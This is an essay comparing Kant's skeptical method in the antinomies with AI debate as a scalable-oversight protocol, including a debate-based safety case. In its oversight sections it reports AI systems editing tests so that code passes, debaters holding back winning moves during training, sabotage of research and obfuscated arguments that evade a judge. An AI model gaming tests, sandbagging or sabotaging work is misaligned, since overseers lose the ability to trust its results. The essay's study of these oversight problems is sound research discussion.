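# Can AI debate expose an illusion without deciding the question? Kant's skeptical method as a model

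## Two ways of setting opposed claims against each other

In *The Antinomy of Pure Reason*, a chapter of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described a way of handling endless disputes that he called the skeptical method. A philosopher who uses it sets two opposed claims against each other and observes the dispute to find out whether both sides are arguing over something unreal, with no intention of naming a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which of them won. The aim was to train AI systems on questions too hard for the human to answer unaided. Both procedures begin with a staged contest, but they differ in what the observer should learn from it. This difference matters most when something is wrong with the question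 itself.

### Kant's skeptical method

Kant defines the skeptical method at A423–4/B451–2 of the *Critique*, where A and B refer to the pages of the first edition (1781) and the second (1787). In Norman Kemp Smith's translation, the method consists of "watching, or rather provoking, a conflict of assertions". Kant uses it to investigate whether the thing in dispute is perhaps "a deceptive appearance which each vainly strives to grasp", without deciding for either side. He adds that neither side could reach a result even if it had no opponent.

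Kant saw a reason to provoke a conflict because he thought that people who reason about matters far from experience do not readily notice their own mistakes. His example of a one-sided illusion is the immaterial soul. The arguments for it rest on an error, but the error lends no support to the opposite view, so nothing disturbs the believer. When the question concerns the world as a whole, both sides have plausible-looking arguments, and the conflict between them makes people notice that something is wrong. It follows, though Kant does not put it this way, that the absence of a conflict proves little, since a question can rest on a mistake without ever producing two well-matched sides.

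Kant's main opponents were the rationalist metaphysicians, who claimed to know things about the soul, the world and God by reasoning alone. In Germany their school went back to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and his follower Christian Wolff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Influence on Kant* takes as a useful starting point the conventional view that Kant's position lay between this school and David Hume's empiricism. The skeptical method belongs to Kant's attack on rational cosmology, the branch of rationalism that studies the "world", meaning everything in space and time. He had targets besides the rationalists there. The encyclopedia's *Kant’s Critique of Metaphysics* explains that each cosmological dispute has a broadly Platonic side, which looks beyond experience for an ultimate beginning, and a broadly Epicurean side, which stays within nature but ends up just as dogmatic.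 In the first dispute, over whether the world is finite or infinite, both sides assume that there is a world and that it must be one or the other.

Kant carefully distinguished the skeptical method from skepticism, the doctrine that knowledge is impossible. Someone who uses the skeptical method seeks certainty about the source of the dispute, according to the Kant Lexicon's *Skeptical*.

Kant also limited the method to claims about what lies beyond all possible experience, because people can test those claims only by checking whether their assertions agree with one another. He wrote that the method would be absurd in mathematics, where a false assertion cannot stay hidden. In experimental science, experience eventually settles disputes, and moral philosophers can present their principles in concrete cases.

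### Scalable oversight and the debate protocol

AI developers train their systems partly by having people rate the output and rewarding what the raters approve. This works only while the raters can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot check directly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as the question of whether a bounded overseer, using far fewer resources, can evaluate and steer a more capable system. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished work directly. They also note that AI systems often cheat in slightly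 misconfigured training environments for programming, for instance by editing the tests so that the code always passes.

Irving and colleagues started from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks people can demonstrate to a system. Others they cannot perform but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip. Harder work may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to spot, so another system has to point it out, and since the criticism may be flawed too, somebody has to be able to criticise the criticism. At the end of that road lies a debate, which in its simplest version has five steps:

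1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge in the fourth step: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge therefore ranks the two speakers, and the ranking is the reward from which both systems learn. Supplying this reward puts the judge under a constraint that Kant's onlooker never faced. After training, users can stop after the second step and take the answer without a debate.

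The scheme rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They do not prove it, and they say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

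In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost immediately, since Bali was by then a sufficient reply to her opening answer. The full case is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debaters follow a single path through it. If both are skilled, each has chosen the best arguments available, so the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

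Irving and colleagues explain how a weak judge could settle questions far beyond her own abilities with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies a solution for H to check, H can solve those in the larger class NP. With two debaters, Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply. Each further exchange adds a layer to this condition: there is a statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially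 with the question's length, optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also give the count for the lower half, up to 8. If she truthfully says four, she needs three primes between 9 and 16, where there are only two. Bob chooses that half. She truthfully gives the count up to 12 as five, so she needs two primes between 13 and 16, and Bob chooses that range. She then gives the count up to 14 as six, so either 15 or 16 has to be prime. She picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is three times five, and Alice loses. Four halvings were enough for sixteen numbers, and a hundred would be enough for about 10³⁰. The judge would still have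 only some sums to do and one number to test.

Irving and colleagues warn that these arguments are "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise cautions against concluding that a human judge could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. The theorem concerns optimal play and does not show that training will produce debaters who play optimally.

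### Debate as a research program in 2025 and 2026

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked out in detail what debate would have to achieve. They drafted a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their imagined system does AI research inside an AI company. It works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The danger is that the system sabotages the research by producing false results. To rule this out, the company would have to defend four claims: that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play; that at that level of play the system errs in no more than a small fraction of cases; that the fraction stays small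 in use because the company goes on training the system by debate; and that so few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their case. The systems might hold back during training and never try certain winning moves, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out. Human judges might repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. A debater might also offer an obfuscated argument, which is plausible but contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. They conclude that the case "is not strong with current techniques".

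One of the lesser problems on their list is that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who rules only on the last part under dispute might never notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant found this type of problem in the cosmological disputes, where he held that both parties are misled by an ambiguity in the idea of the world.

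In a later protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either contests one of these or objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose she rests her claim on a majority of the published papers in a field. If she counts 50 out of 99 in her favour, a single bad paper could reverse the result, so Bob wins with the second objection. If she counts two thirds in her favour and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one of her supporting papers at random and catch her at least a quarter of the time, so a modest number of repeated debates will almost certainly expose her. Li and colleagues prove that honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question under this protocol, but only for problems that can be broken down so that small errors don't change the conclusion.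 They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

The problem of obfuscated arguments is therefore under control in some cases and open in the rest. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, said in an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026 that none of the methods in use "definitely work at scale". He added that when current models reason back and forth against each other, the exchange breaks down after a few turns. By then Irving had left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that keeps debate as one of several research bets, "all of which could fail". *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still considers debate the leading protocol for scalable oversight, but objects that most of the favourable experiments withhold the reference material from the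 judge.

### Where the two procedures part

Kant's method and AI debate both need two opposed claims, a case for each, and an onlooker who argues for neither. In a debate the onlooker is a judge who names a winner, while Kant's onlooker reaches a conclusion about the question itself.

Suppose that the traveller cannot get any time off this year. Then Alaska and Bali are both wrong answers, although what Alice said about the passport and what Bob said about the expedited service may both be true. The question rested on a false presupposition, an assumption behind every answer on offer. A judge who follows the 2018 rules can say "Alice" or "Bob", and neither verdict records that the presupposition was false. The mathematics has the same gap, because Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program that outputs a single bit, true or false, and Li and colleagues still model human judgment that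 way. This does no harm when the question is how many primes there are up to 16, which has a definite answer. It is much less clear that every question people will want to debate is like that. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a related problem, in which a protocol may verify the right proposition and still leave the judge with an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose for her.

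In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, a question gets no answer if small changes in the inputs would change the result. This resembles abstaining for lack of knowledge, and it leaves open whether the question was a sound one, which is what Kant wanted to know.

There is also reason to be careful in applying Kant's skeptical method to AI debate, because he reserved it for claims that nobody could check. The judge of a debate usually can't check a claim because she lacks the time or skill, but somebody better equipped could. A dispute over a bug in a long program may look as hopeless to her as a dispute over the age of the universe looked to Kant, even though there is a definite answer to whether the program contains the bug.

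Nobody appears to have published work applying Kant's method to AI debate, so this comparison is original analysis based on both literatures, not an established position in either field. It raises the question of whether a debate can show that a question rests on a false presupposition without deciding that question, and what the judge would have to do. The 2018 rules for AI debate don't address this.

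## How Kant stages a conflict and what he concludes from it

Kant applied the skeptical method to four disputes about the world as a whole. He called each one an antinomy, a pair of opposed claims (a thesis and an antithesis) that each have a seemingly sound proof. In the first antinomy, the thesis is that the world has a beginning in time and limits in space, and the antithesis is that it has neither.

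### The two proofs

Kant asks only about past time, because the present depends on what came before it and not on what will come after. Kant proves that the world has a beginning like this:

1. Suppose that the world has no beginning.
2. Then an infinite series of states of the world has already passed by at any moment we choose.
3. But an infinite series is one that nobody can ever complete by going through its members one after another.
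4. So an infinite series of states cannot have passed by, and the world must have a beginning.

He proves that it has no beginning like this:

1. Suppose that the world has a beginning.
2. A thing that begins exists after a time in which it did not exist, so an empty time came before the world.
3. All the moments of an empty time are alike, so nothing could make the world start at one of them and not at another.
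4. So nothing can come into being in an empty time. Many things within the world can begin, but the world itself cannot.

The arguments about space are similar. If the world were infinitely large, it would contain infinitely many things at once. Kant argues that we could think of them as a single whole only by adding them up one by one. That would take an infinite time, and he has just argued that an infinite time cannot have passed. If the world were finite, it would lie in unlimited empty space and have to stand in some relation to it. But empty space is not an object, so this would be a relation to nothing.

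The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all of these proofs are indirect. Each side argues that the other's claim is impossible and concludes that its own is true. Kant offers no positive evidence for either a first moment or an endless past. Broad (1955) observes that refuting one claim proves the other only if the two together cover every possibility.

Kant says that he did not argue like a lawyer who exploits an opponent's carelessness. He says he could have defended the thesis with a flawed argument that defines an infinite quantity as the greatest possible one. Since we can always add one more unit, no quantity is the greatest, and so an infinite world is impossible. Kant rejects this argument because the definition is wrong. An infinite quantity is greater than any number, which does not make it a maximum, so the argument does not refute what the other side claims.

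### From conflict to suspicion

A person who finds both proofs convincing has to believe that the world began and that it cannot have begun. Kant warns against responding by despairing of reason altogether, or by clinging to one side without giving the other a fair hearing.

Kant devotes a section of the chapter to why people cling to one side. He thinks a world with a beginning appeals to them because it seems to support morality and religion, and because it gives explanation a place to stop. The view that nature has no beginning keeps investigators within the limits of possible experience, where they can make progress, but they always have to look for an earlier state. These interests explain why the parties stay on their own sides even though neither knows more than the other. Kant thinks someone free of all these interests would waver endlessly, convinced one day that the will is free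 and the next that everything is simply nature.

Kant does not allow us to plead ignorance, though that would also be a natural response. In natural science, he says, many questions will stay unanswered because the facts lie outside us and we may never get at them. But even if all of nature lay open to our senses, no experience could give us a finished survey of the world as a whole. The completed whole therefore exists only as an idea, and the cause of our failure to answer questions about it must lie in that idea. Kant compares this to the ratio between a circle's circumference and its diameter. Mathematicians could not express it exactly in whole numbers, but they did not conclude that the matter must remain uncertain. Johann Heinrich Lambert proved that no such expression exists.

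In section 5 of the chapter, Kant offers a test for yes-or-no questions. He sets the proofs aside and asks what we would gain from either answer. If both answers lead to nonsense, we have good reason to examine whether the question rests on "a groundless presupposition". He adds that a false idea is often easier to detect from its consequences than by looking at the idea alone.

Kant applies the test to the age of the world. If the world has no beginning, it is too large for any concept we could form by tracing its history backwards, because we would never reach the end. If it has a beginning, it is too small, because under the laws by which we investigate nature, we must still ask what came before the first state. He gets the same result with matter. If matter has infinitely many parts, nobody can finish dividing it. If the division stops at a smallest part, that part still takes up space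 and so has parts of its own. He treats chains of causes and the idea of a necessary being the same way.

A mismatch between two things does not show which of them is at fault. When a ball will not go through a hole, Kant says, we can equally well call the ball too large or the hole too small. But when a coat does not fit, we say that the coat is too short, not that the man is too tall, because the coat exists for the sake of the man. Kant thinks that ideas must fit possible experience as a coat must fit a man, so he blames the idea of the world for the mismatch. Kemp Smith (1918), in *A Commentary to Kant's 'Critique of Pure Reason'*, points out that Kant is not consistent. Earlier in the chapter, Kant described the conflict as one between what reason demands and what the understanding can supply, and he did not condemn the demands merely because experience cannot meet them. Kant's argument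 therefore needs a further premise about which side is the standard.

At this stage, Kant claims only "a well-grounded suspicion" that both sides may depend on a fictitious idea of how the world as a whole is available to us. He is right to be modest, because an answer might be true even if nobody could ever confirm it.

### How Kant locates the mistake

Kant turns the suspicion into a diagnosis using transcendental idealism, a doctrine he defended earlier in the book. It holds that the things we perceive in space and time are appearances, which do not exist in that form apart from our ways of perceiving. He contrasts them with things in themselves, which exist independently of us and which we cannot know. Kant calls someone who treats appearances as things in themselves a transcendental realist.

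In section 7 he traces the whole conflict to one argument. By a thing's conditions he means what it depends on, as a state of the world depends on an earlier state and a body depends on its parts. The argument runs:

1. If something that depends on conditions is there, the complete series of its conditions is there too.
2. The objects of our senses are there, and they depend on conditions.
3. So the complete series of their conditions is there.

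Both parties need this conclusion. One says the complete series of past states has a first member, the other says it has none, and neither asks whether there is a complete series at all. Kant accepts the first premise for things in themselves. For appearances, he accepts only the weaker claim that we can and should always look for an earlier condition. Tracing the series of past states is then a task we can continue, and the series exists only as far as we have traced it. The argument seems valid because its first premise is about conditioned things in general and its second is about appearances.

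The search for earlier states is roughly like a novel that its author is still writing. We can always ask for another chapter, but it is a mistake to ask whether the complete list of chapters is finite or infinite, because no complete list exists yet. However, the author may finish the book one day, while Kant thinks nobody could finish the search for earlier states.

Kant allows some questions about things that nobody has observed. He accepts that the moon may have unseen inhabitants, by which he means that we might come across them as our experience expands. He says much the same about stars a hundred times farther away than the most distant ones we can see. Problems arise only when somebody asks about the absolute total.

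Kant recognises that this diagnosis does not settle the dispute. He has shown that both sides argue badly, but one of them could still be right, because it seems obvious that the world either has a beginning or has none. He therefore still has to show that the two claims can be false together.

The order of these steps matters to anyone copying the method. The conflict gave Kant a reason to look for a shared mistake, and he found it by analysing an argument that neither side had questioned. If he had kept watching the two sides refute each other, he might never have found it, because each side needed the premise for its own case.

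### What Kant had first hoped for

The practice of setting argument against argument is older than Kant. *Skepticism and the Development of the Transcendental Dialectic* (Chance, 2012) reconstructs his sources for it from students' notes on his logic lectures, mainly those of the early 1770s. Kant traced the method to the ancient skeptic Pyrrho of Elis, whose school is best known through the writings of Sextus Empiricus. He described a Pyrrhonian as someone who weighs the grounds for and against a claim and postpones judgment until they are sufficient. Chance notes that Kant's Pyrrhonian seeks knowledge, whereas Sextus wrote of a search for peace of mind. Kant saw Hume as the method's leading modern user. According to one set of notes, he praised Hume for setting out all the grounds for one side and then arguing just as eloquently for the other.

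Chance argues that Kant at first expected far more from this procedure than he did in 1781. In a private note dated to 1772, Kant compared two ways of criticising metaphysics: looking for fallacies in a proof, and setting an equally convincing proof of the opposite against it. He judged the second way best. He then believed that metaphysical errors came from confusing the conditions of sensory knowledge with the conditions of things themselves. He thought people could avoid this confusion by following a rule, and could use pairs of opposed proofs to find where they had broken it and correct themselves.

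By the end of the decade, Kant had come to think that the illusion behind these errors is unavoidable, so no rule could remove it. He had also decided that errors about the soul and about God do not come in well-matched pairs, so nobody could find them by staging a conflict. On Chance's account, the method has only a supporting role in the *Critique*, where it helps to identify the antinomies and makes Kant's solution to them more plausible. Kant calls it "an entirely vain attempt" to end reason's conflict with itself by this method alone.

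The evidence for the earlier view consists of a few notes and sketches. Chance himself warns against reading too much into the note of 1772, because even then Kant used a separate theory of possible experience to decide which objects we can know. But it is clear enough that the longer Kant worked on the problem, the less he thought opposed proofs could achieve by themselves.

### When the method applies

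Kant sets conditions for a conflict worth provoking. Both sides must argue sincerely and competently, or the conflict may show only that one of them was careless. The question must be one that people inevitably encounter when they reason, not one made up for a special purpose. The illusion behind it must also be natural, so that it persists even after we recognize it.

Kemp Smith explains this last condition with illusions of the senses. The rising moon still looks larger than the moon overhead, and the distant ocean still looks higher than the water at the shore, even when we know they are not. Transcendental illusion, Kant's name for the natural error of reason in these disputes, works similarly. We start from a sensible rule, to keep looking for the condition of whatever we have found, and the complete series of conditions comes to seem already there. Chance reads Kant as holding that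 a person can be subject to the illusion without being deceived by it. Someone who accepts the diagnosis will still feel that the world must be either finite or infinite, so that feeling is not evidence for or against the diagnosis.

The case of the traveller who cannot get any time off this year meets neither of the last two conditions. He just happened to ask whether to go to Alaska or Bali, and the question stops being puzzling once he learns that he has no leave. The question does rest on a false presupposition, but Kant's method isn't needed to discover it.

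Kant's limits on the skeptical method fit these conditions. He called it absurd only in mathematics. He considered it merely dispensable in experimental science and moral philosophy, and he granted that doubt could help scientists by slowing them down.

Kant was too confident about mathematics. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves and asked whether it is a member of itself. If it is, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Mathematicians concluded that there is no such set, so the question had a false presupposition and failed the test Kant had devised for metaphysics. But nobody could tell from the contradiction alone which assumption to give up. That took separate analysis, in mathematics as in metaphysics, and in 1908 Russell and Ernst Zermelo published different repairs.

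### Do the proofs hold?

Kant's conflict is informative only if both proofs are good, and many readers have denied that they are. The argument for a beginning in time has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. Arthur Schopenhauer accused Kant of replacing a series that has no beginning with one that has no end. A series with no beginning can still end, as the negative whole numbers …, −3, −2, −1 do at −1. Russell suspected that Kant had imagined a mind travelling backwards from the present, which would never arrive, and had confused this with the history of the world, which runs forwards and has reached today. In Russell's view, Kant could claim at most that nobody can complete an infinite series in a finite time. This implies only that a world without a beginning has existed for an infinite time, which its defenders already accept.

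Hegel also attacked this proof. He objected that Kant begins by picking a given moment at which the past series ends, and that such a moment is already a limit in time, so Kant assumes what he wants to prove. This objection is weaker than Schopenhauer's, because both sides of Kant's conflict agree that the past ends at the present and disagree only about whether it had a start.

Kant's defenders answer that the proof concerns wholes, so the time anyone would need for counting is irrelevant. Kant says in his remarks on the thesis that we can think of an infinite world as a whole only by putting it together from its parts, and that the idea of completing this process contradicts the idea of infinity. Henry Allison, one of Kant's best-known modern defenders, develops the argument along these lines. White (1982), in a doctoral dissertation at Edinburgh, also defends the arguments on both sides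 as valid, provided that the world we perceive is real in itself.

This reply meets the objection about counting, but it assumes that the world is a whole only if somebody could assemble it piece by piece, and a realist can reject that assumption. Kemp Smith objects that Kant moves from what we cannot grasp to what cannot exist, and he quotes Kant's earlier dissertation of 1770 against him. There Kant had written that some intellect, though not a human one, might take in an infinite multitude at a single glance.

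The proof that the world has no beginning has a different weakness. Kemp Smith asks what Kant means by "the world". If he means only the material world, something else might have existed before it and caused it. If he means everything there is, then saying that it began implies that nothing could have caused it, which most people would reject before the argument starts. Kant also assumes that a beginning needs an earlier empty time. In the simplest big bang models, time itself has a finite past, so no empty time came before the universe. Kant knew of philosophers who proposed a limit to the world without an empty time before it. He replied that they had quietly replaced the world of the senses with one that only the intellect can conceive, but this reply has little force against a physical theory of space and time.

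### Does Kant assume his own conclusion?

A further objection is that Kant brings his idealism into the argument too early. Kemp Smith makes this charge against the proof that the world has no limits in space. In that proof, Kant says that a limited world would stand in a relation to nothing, because space is not an object, and he adds a long note setting out his own theory of space. Kemp Smith replies that ordinary people think of space as something real and have no great difficulty imagining a world inside it.

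Kant can answer that his rationalist opponents, the followers of Leibniz, denied that space is a real thing, and he says he agrees with them. But they also denied that a finite world needs empty space around it. The proof therefore works only against someone who accepts that space is not a real thing but still insists that a finite world would have to lie in it.

The diagnosis is open to the same complaint on a larger scale. Kant starts from the claim that he has already proved transcendental idealism, and readers who were not convinced by that proof have no reason to agree that the series of past states is only a task. His defenders reply that the conflict itself does not depend on idealism. If both proofs follow from realist premises, as White maintains, then realists have contradicted themselves and must resolve the contradiction. Kant then uses this as an indirect argument for idealism.

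Someone who accepts the conflict can still reject Kant's resolution of it. Houlgate (2016), in *Hegel, Kant and the Antinomies of Pure Reason*, reports that Hegel thought the antinomies highly significant but Kant's resolution of them "trivial". Hegel complained that Kant had kept the contradiction out of the world by moving it into the mind. In the *Science of Logic*, Hegel traces the contradiction in the same pair of proofs to the concept of quantity, since every limited amount leads endlessly to another.

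The defenders' reply also depends on whether the proofs are sound. If only the proof of a beginning fails, the opposite claim still has a proof in its favour and nothing against it, and an onlooker should conclude that the world has no beginning. Schopenhauer thought so, since he regarded Kant's antitheses as sound and his theses as sophistry. If both proofs fail, as Kemp Smith believed, then neither side has established anything, and the age of the world is an open question that may well have an answer. In either case the deadlock was only apparent, and a bad argument would have misled an onlooker who took the deadlock as a sign that the question was unsound. Kant could still have rejected the question because of his idealism, but he would not have needed to stage the conflict.

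## When two opposed answers can both be false

Kant still had to explain how two claims that seem to cover every possibility can both be false. In section 7 of the chapter, he uses smell as an example. If someone says that every body smells either good or bad, they leave out bodies with no smell, such as a clean pane of glass, and both descriptions are false of the glass. But every body must either smell good or not smell good, and the glass does not smell good because it has no smell.

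### Contradictories and contraries

"Smells good" and "does not smell good" are contradictories, so exactly one of them must be true of any body. "Smells good" and "smells bad" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Kant called the opposition between contradictories "analytical" and the opposition between "the world is infinite" and "the world is finite" "dialectical". He wrote that one of two dialectically opposed claims "says something more than is required for a simple contradiction". Similarly, "smells bad" denies that the body smells good and adds that it has a smell.

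People easily overlook the added claim that a body has a smell, as long as it is true. If every body smelled either good or bad, exactly one of the two descriptions would fit each body, and nobody would have a reason to distinguish the pair from contradictories. Kant thinks something similar happened in the dispute about the world. "The world is infinite" and "the world is not infinite" are contradictories. But someone who calls the world finite denies that it is infinite and adds that it has a definite size in itself. We can therefore deny that the world is infinite without affirming that it is finite. The two parties think one of them must be right because both assume that the world exists as a complete thing, regardless of how far anyone has traced its history.

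Kant found older examples in Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC whom Plato accused of proving things and then overturning them just to show off. Zeno held that God is neither in motion nor at rest. Kant guesses that Zeno meant the universe by "God", and defends the claim on that reading. A thing moves if it changes its place and rests if it keeps it. All places are inside the universe, so the universe has no place to change or keep. It is also neither similar nor dissimilar to anything else, because nothing else exists. In each case, both opposed claims depend on what Kant calls "an inadmissible condition", and neither can be true without it.

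### From two refutations to a false presupposition

Kant turned this observation into an argument with a definite conclusion. Let P be the assumption that both sides share, and let A and B be their answers:

1. If P is true, then A or B is true.
2. A is false.
3. B is false.
4. So P is false.

In Kant's version, at A506–7/B534–5, P is the claim that the world is a whole existing in itself, A is the claim that it is finite, and B is the claim that it is infinite. He uses the proof of the antithesis to refute A and the proof of the thesis to refute B, and concludes that the world is not a whole existing in itself. He offers this as an indirect proof of transcendental idealism for readers who were not convinced by the direct proof earlier in the book.

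A standard proof that √2 is irrational can be put in the same form. Suppose two people believe that some fraction p/q, in lowest terms, equals √2, but disagree about whether q is odd or even. One shows that q cannot be even. Squaring both sides gives p² = 2q², so p is even, and if q were even too, the fraction would not be in lowest terms. The other shows that q cannot be odd. Since p is even, it equals 2r for some whole number r, so 4r² = 2q² and q² = 2r², which makes q even. Both refutations are correct, so no fraction equals √2. Neither person has won, and there is no fact about q left to discover.

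Both refutations in this example rely on P, because they start from the supposed fraction. Kant likewise says that his proofs are well-grounded on the supposition that the world we perceive is a thing in itself. Strictly, then, lines 2 and 3 should say "if P is true, A is false" and "if P is true, B is false". The conclusion still follows, because P now implies a contradiction. But someone who has given up P can no longer cite the two refutations as reasons to reject A and B. They can still reject both, because neither can be true unless P is.

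### What the argument needs

The argument fails if either refutation is unsound or if P allows possibilities other than A and B. For example, showing that a traveller can get to neither Alaska nor Bali does not prove that he has no leave this year, because he might still go to Hawaii.

The argument also fails to show that P is false if it relies on another premise that is just as doubtful. If the refutation of A also assumes such a premise, Q, the argument shows only that P and Q are not both true, and a defender of A may be happy to give up Q. This problem does not arise with the fraction, because the only other premises are undisputed rules of arithmetic.

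Kobe (2018), in *Exit from the self–incurred contradiction*, holds Kant to two similar requirements. The opposition must be exhaustive and well defined, and the proofs must convince Kant's opponents on their own terms, without assuming his idealism. Kobe concludes that the proofs fail the second requirement. Kant's reasons for treating the past as something we put together step by step come from his own theory of experience. Leibniz could also reject the empty time before the world began, because he held that time is an order among existing things and so began with the world.

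Kobe compares the first antinomy to the correspondence between Leibniz and Samuel Clarke, who defended Isaac Newton's view that space and time exist independently of the things in them. Each showed that the other's theory led to a contradiction, but only by reading his own view of space and time into it. Taken on its own terms, each theory was consistent. Leibniz and Clarke even agreed that the world had a beginning, since both were Christians. An onlooker who saw both attacks succeed would have been wrong to infer that both men relied on the same false assumption.

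Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish idealism. Kant infers from "the world is not a whole existing in itself" that appearances are nothing outside our representations. But someone could accept the premise and still hold that stars and stones exist independently of us, as long as they do not add up to one complete whole. Kant would reply that if conditioned things exist in themselves, the complete series of their conditions does too. That principle is a further premise, however, and a realist can reject it.

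### Why refuting an opponent proves so little

Near the end of the *Critique* (A789–94/B817–22), Kant forbids metaphysicians to prove a claim by refuting its opposite. He understands the appeal of such indirect proofs, since a single false consequence is enough to refute a claim, while proving one directly may require surveying a long series of grounds. People also grasp a contradiction more vividly than even the best chain of reasons. But he thinks an indirect proof cannot show us why the claim is true, as a direct proof does.

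Kant permits indirect proofs in mathematics because mathematicians cannot mistake a limit on human thought for a fact about what they study. Natural scientists can generally avoid this mistake by comparing observations repeatedly, he says, though indirect proofs are seldom of much use to them. Metaphysicians have no such protection, and Kant describes two ways they go wrong. They may treat a claim as refuted when they have shown only that we cannot conceive how it could be true. For example, we cannot conceive of a being that exists with unconditional necessity, but it does not follow that there is none. Or both sides of a dispute may rely on an impossible concept. Kant then applies an old rule that what does not exist has no properties, so whatever either side affirms or denies about it is wrong.

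The parties to the first antinomy make the second mistake. Someone who proves that the world is not finite has shown only that if the world is a complete whole, it is infinite, and the opponent has shown only that if it is a complete whole, it is finite. Each party drops the condition and asserts the rest as proven. The two conditionals can both be true, provided that the world is not a complete whole.

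Kant compares people who argue like this to a champion who defends the honour of his party by offering to fight anyone who questions it. The fights show only who is stronger when attacking. Spectators who see each fighter win and lose in turn start to doubt whether there is anything to fight about. Kant says that they are not entitled to this doubt, and that they should instead demand that each fighter prove his own position directly. In section 7 of the antinomy chapter he had said nearly the opposite, that the parties' skill in refuting each other is evidence that they are "really quarrelling about nothing". The passages are compatible if victories on both sides are some evidence that a dispute is empty but not enough to establish it. In section 7 Kant had also diagnosed the mistake that both parties make, which the spectators have not done.

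Kant's own proof of idealism is also indirect, so he may seem to break his own rule. He can reply that P and "P is false" are contradictories, so refuting P leaves only one possibility. This reply supports the negative conclusion that the world is not a whole existing in itself, but not the further step to idealism. He also had little choice of method. Loparić (1991), in *Kant on Indirect Proofs*, observes that we cannot in general find the contradiction in a realist's concepts by analysing them directly, and that Kant found it by studying what followed from them. An indirect argument can therefore be a good way to test P even when it is a bad way to choose between A and B.

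### When both answers may be true

Kant treats the last two antinomies differently and suggests that both sides might be correct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the third, the thesis is that natural causes are not enough and that there must also be a first, uncaused power to start a series of events, which he calls transcendental freedom. The antithesis is that everything happens through natural causes alone. The fourth is about whether a necessary being exists. In both, the antithesis is true of nature as it appears to us, where every cause has an earlier cause, and the thesis may be true of something outside space and time. Kant claims only that idealism leaves room for this, not that he has proved anyone is free.

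A dispute of this kind can also arise over something trivial, as when two people argue about whether the bakery opens on Sundays. The bakery has two branches, and one person is thinking of the branch that opens on Sundays while the other is thinking of the one that stays closed. Both falsely assume that there is only one shop, and once they drop that assumption they can both be right.

The solution does not work for the first two antinomies because both sides there are talking only about things in space and time, so there is no second realm in which one of them could be right. Yet Kant blames all four disputes on the same assumption, that appearances are things in themselves. In the first antinomy, neither answer can be true without this assumption, whereas in the third the answers need it only in order to conflict. An onlooker who has found a false presupposition therefore still has to work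 out whether the answers depend on it for their truth or only for their conflict before dismissing them both.

### False, or neither true nor false?

Kant was inconsistent about what is wrong with the answers to a question that rests on a false presupposition. *Infinity* (2016), a book chapter on the antinomies, notes that he sometimes suggests his principles discredit the questions themselves, but also suggests that both answers may be false in the first two antinomies. In a note on the soul, he calls a question about something we cannot describe at all "entirely null and void" and quotes a saying that no answer is itself an answer. Twentieth-century philosophers of language took up this issue with a much simpler example.

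France has no king, so if we listed everything that is bald and everything that is not, the present King of France would appear on neither list. Yet it seems that either "the present King of France is bald" or "the present King of France ..." must be true. *On Denoting* (Russell, 1905) argues that the first statement is false. On its analysis, the statement means that exactly one entity is now King of France and that this entity is bald. The first part is false, so the whole statement is false.

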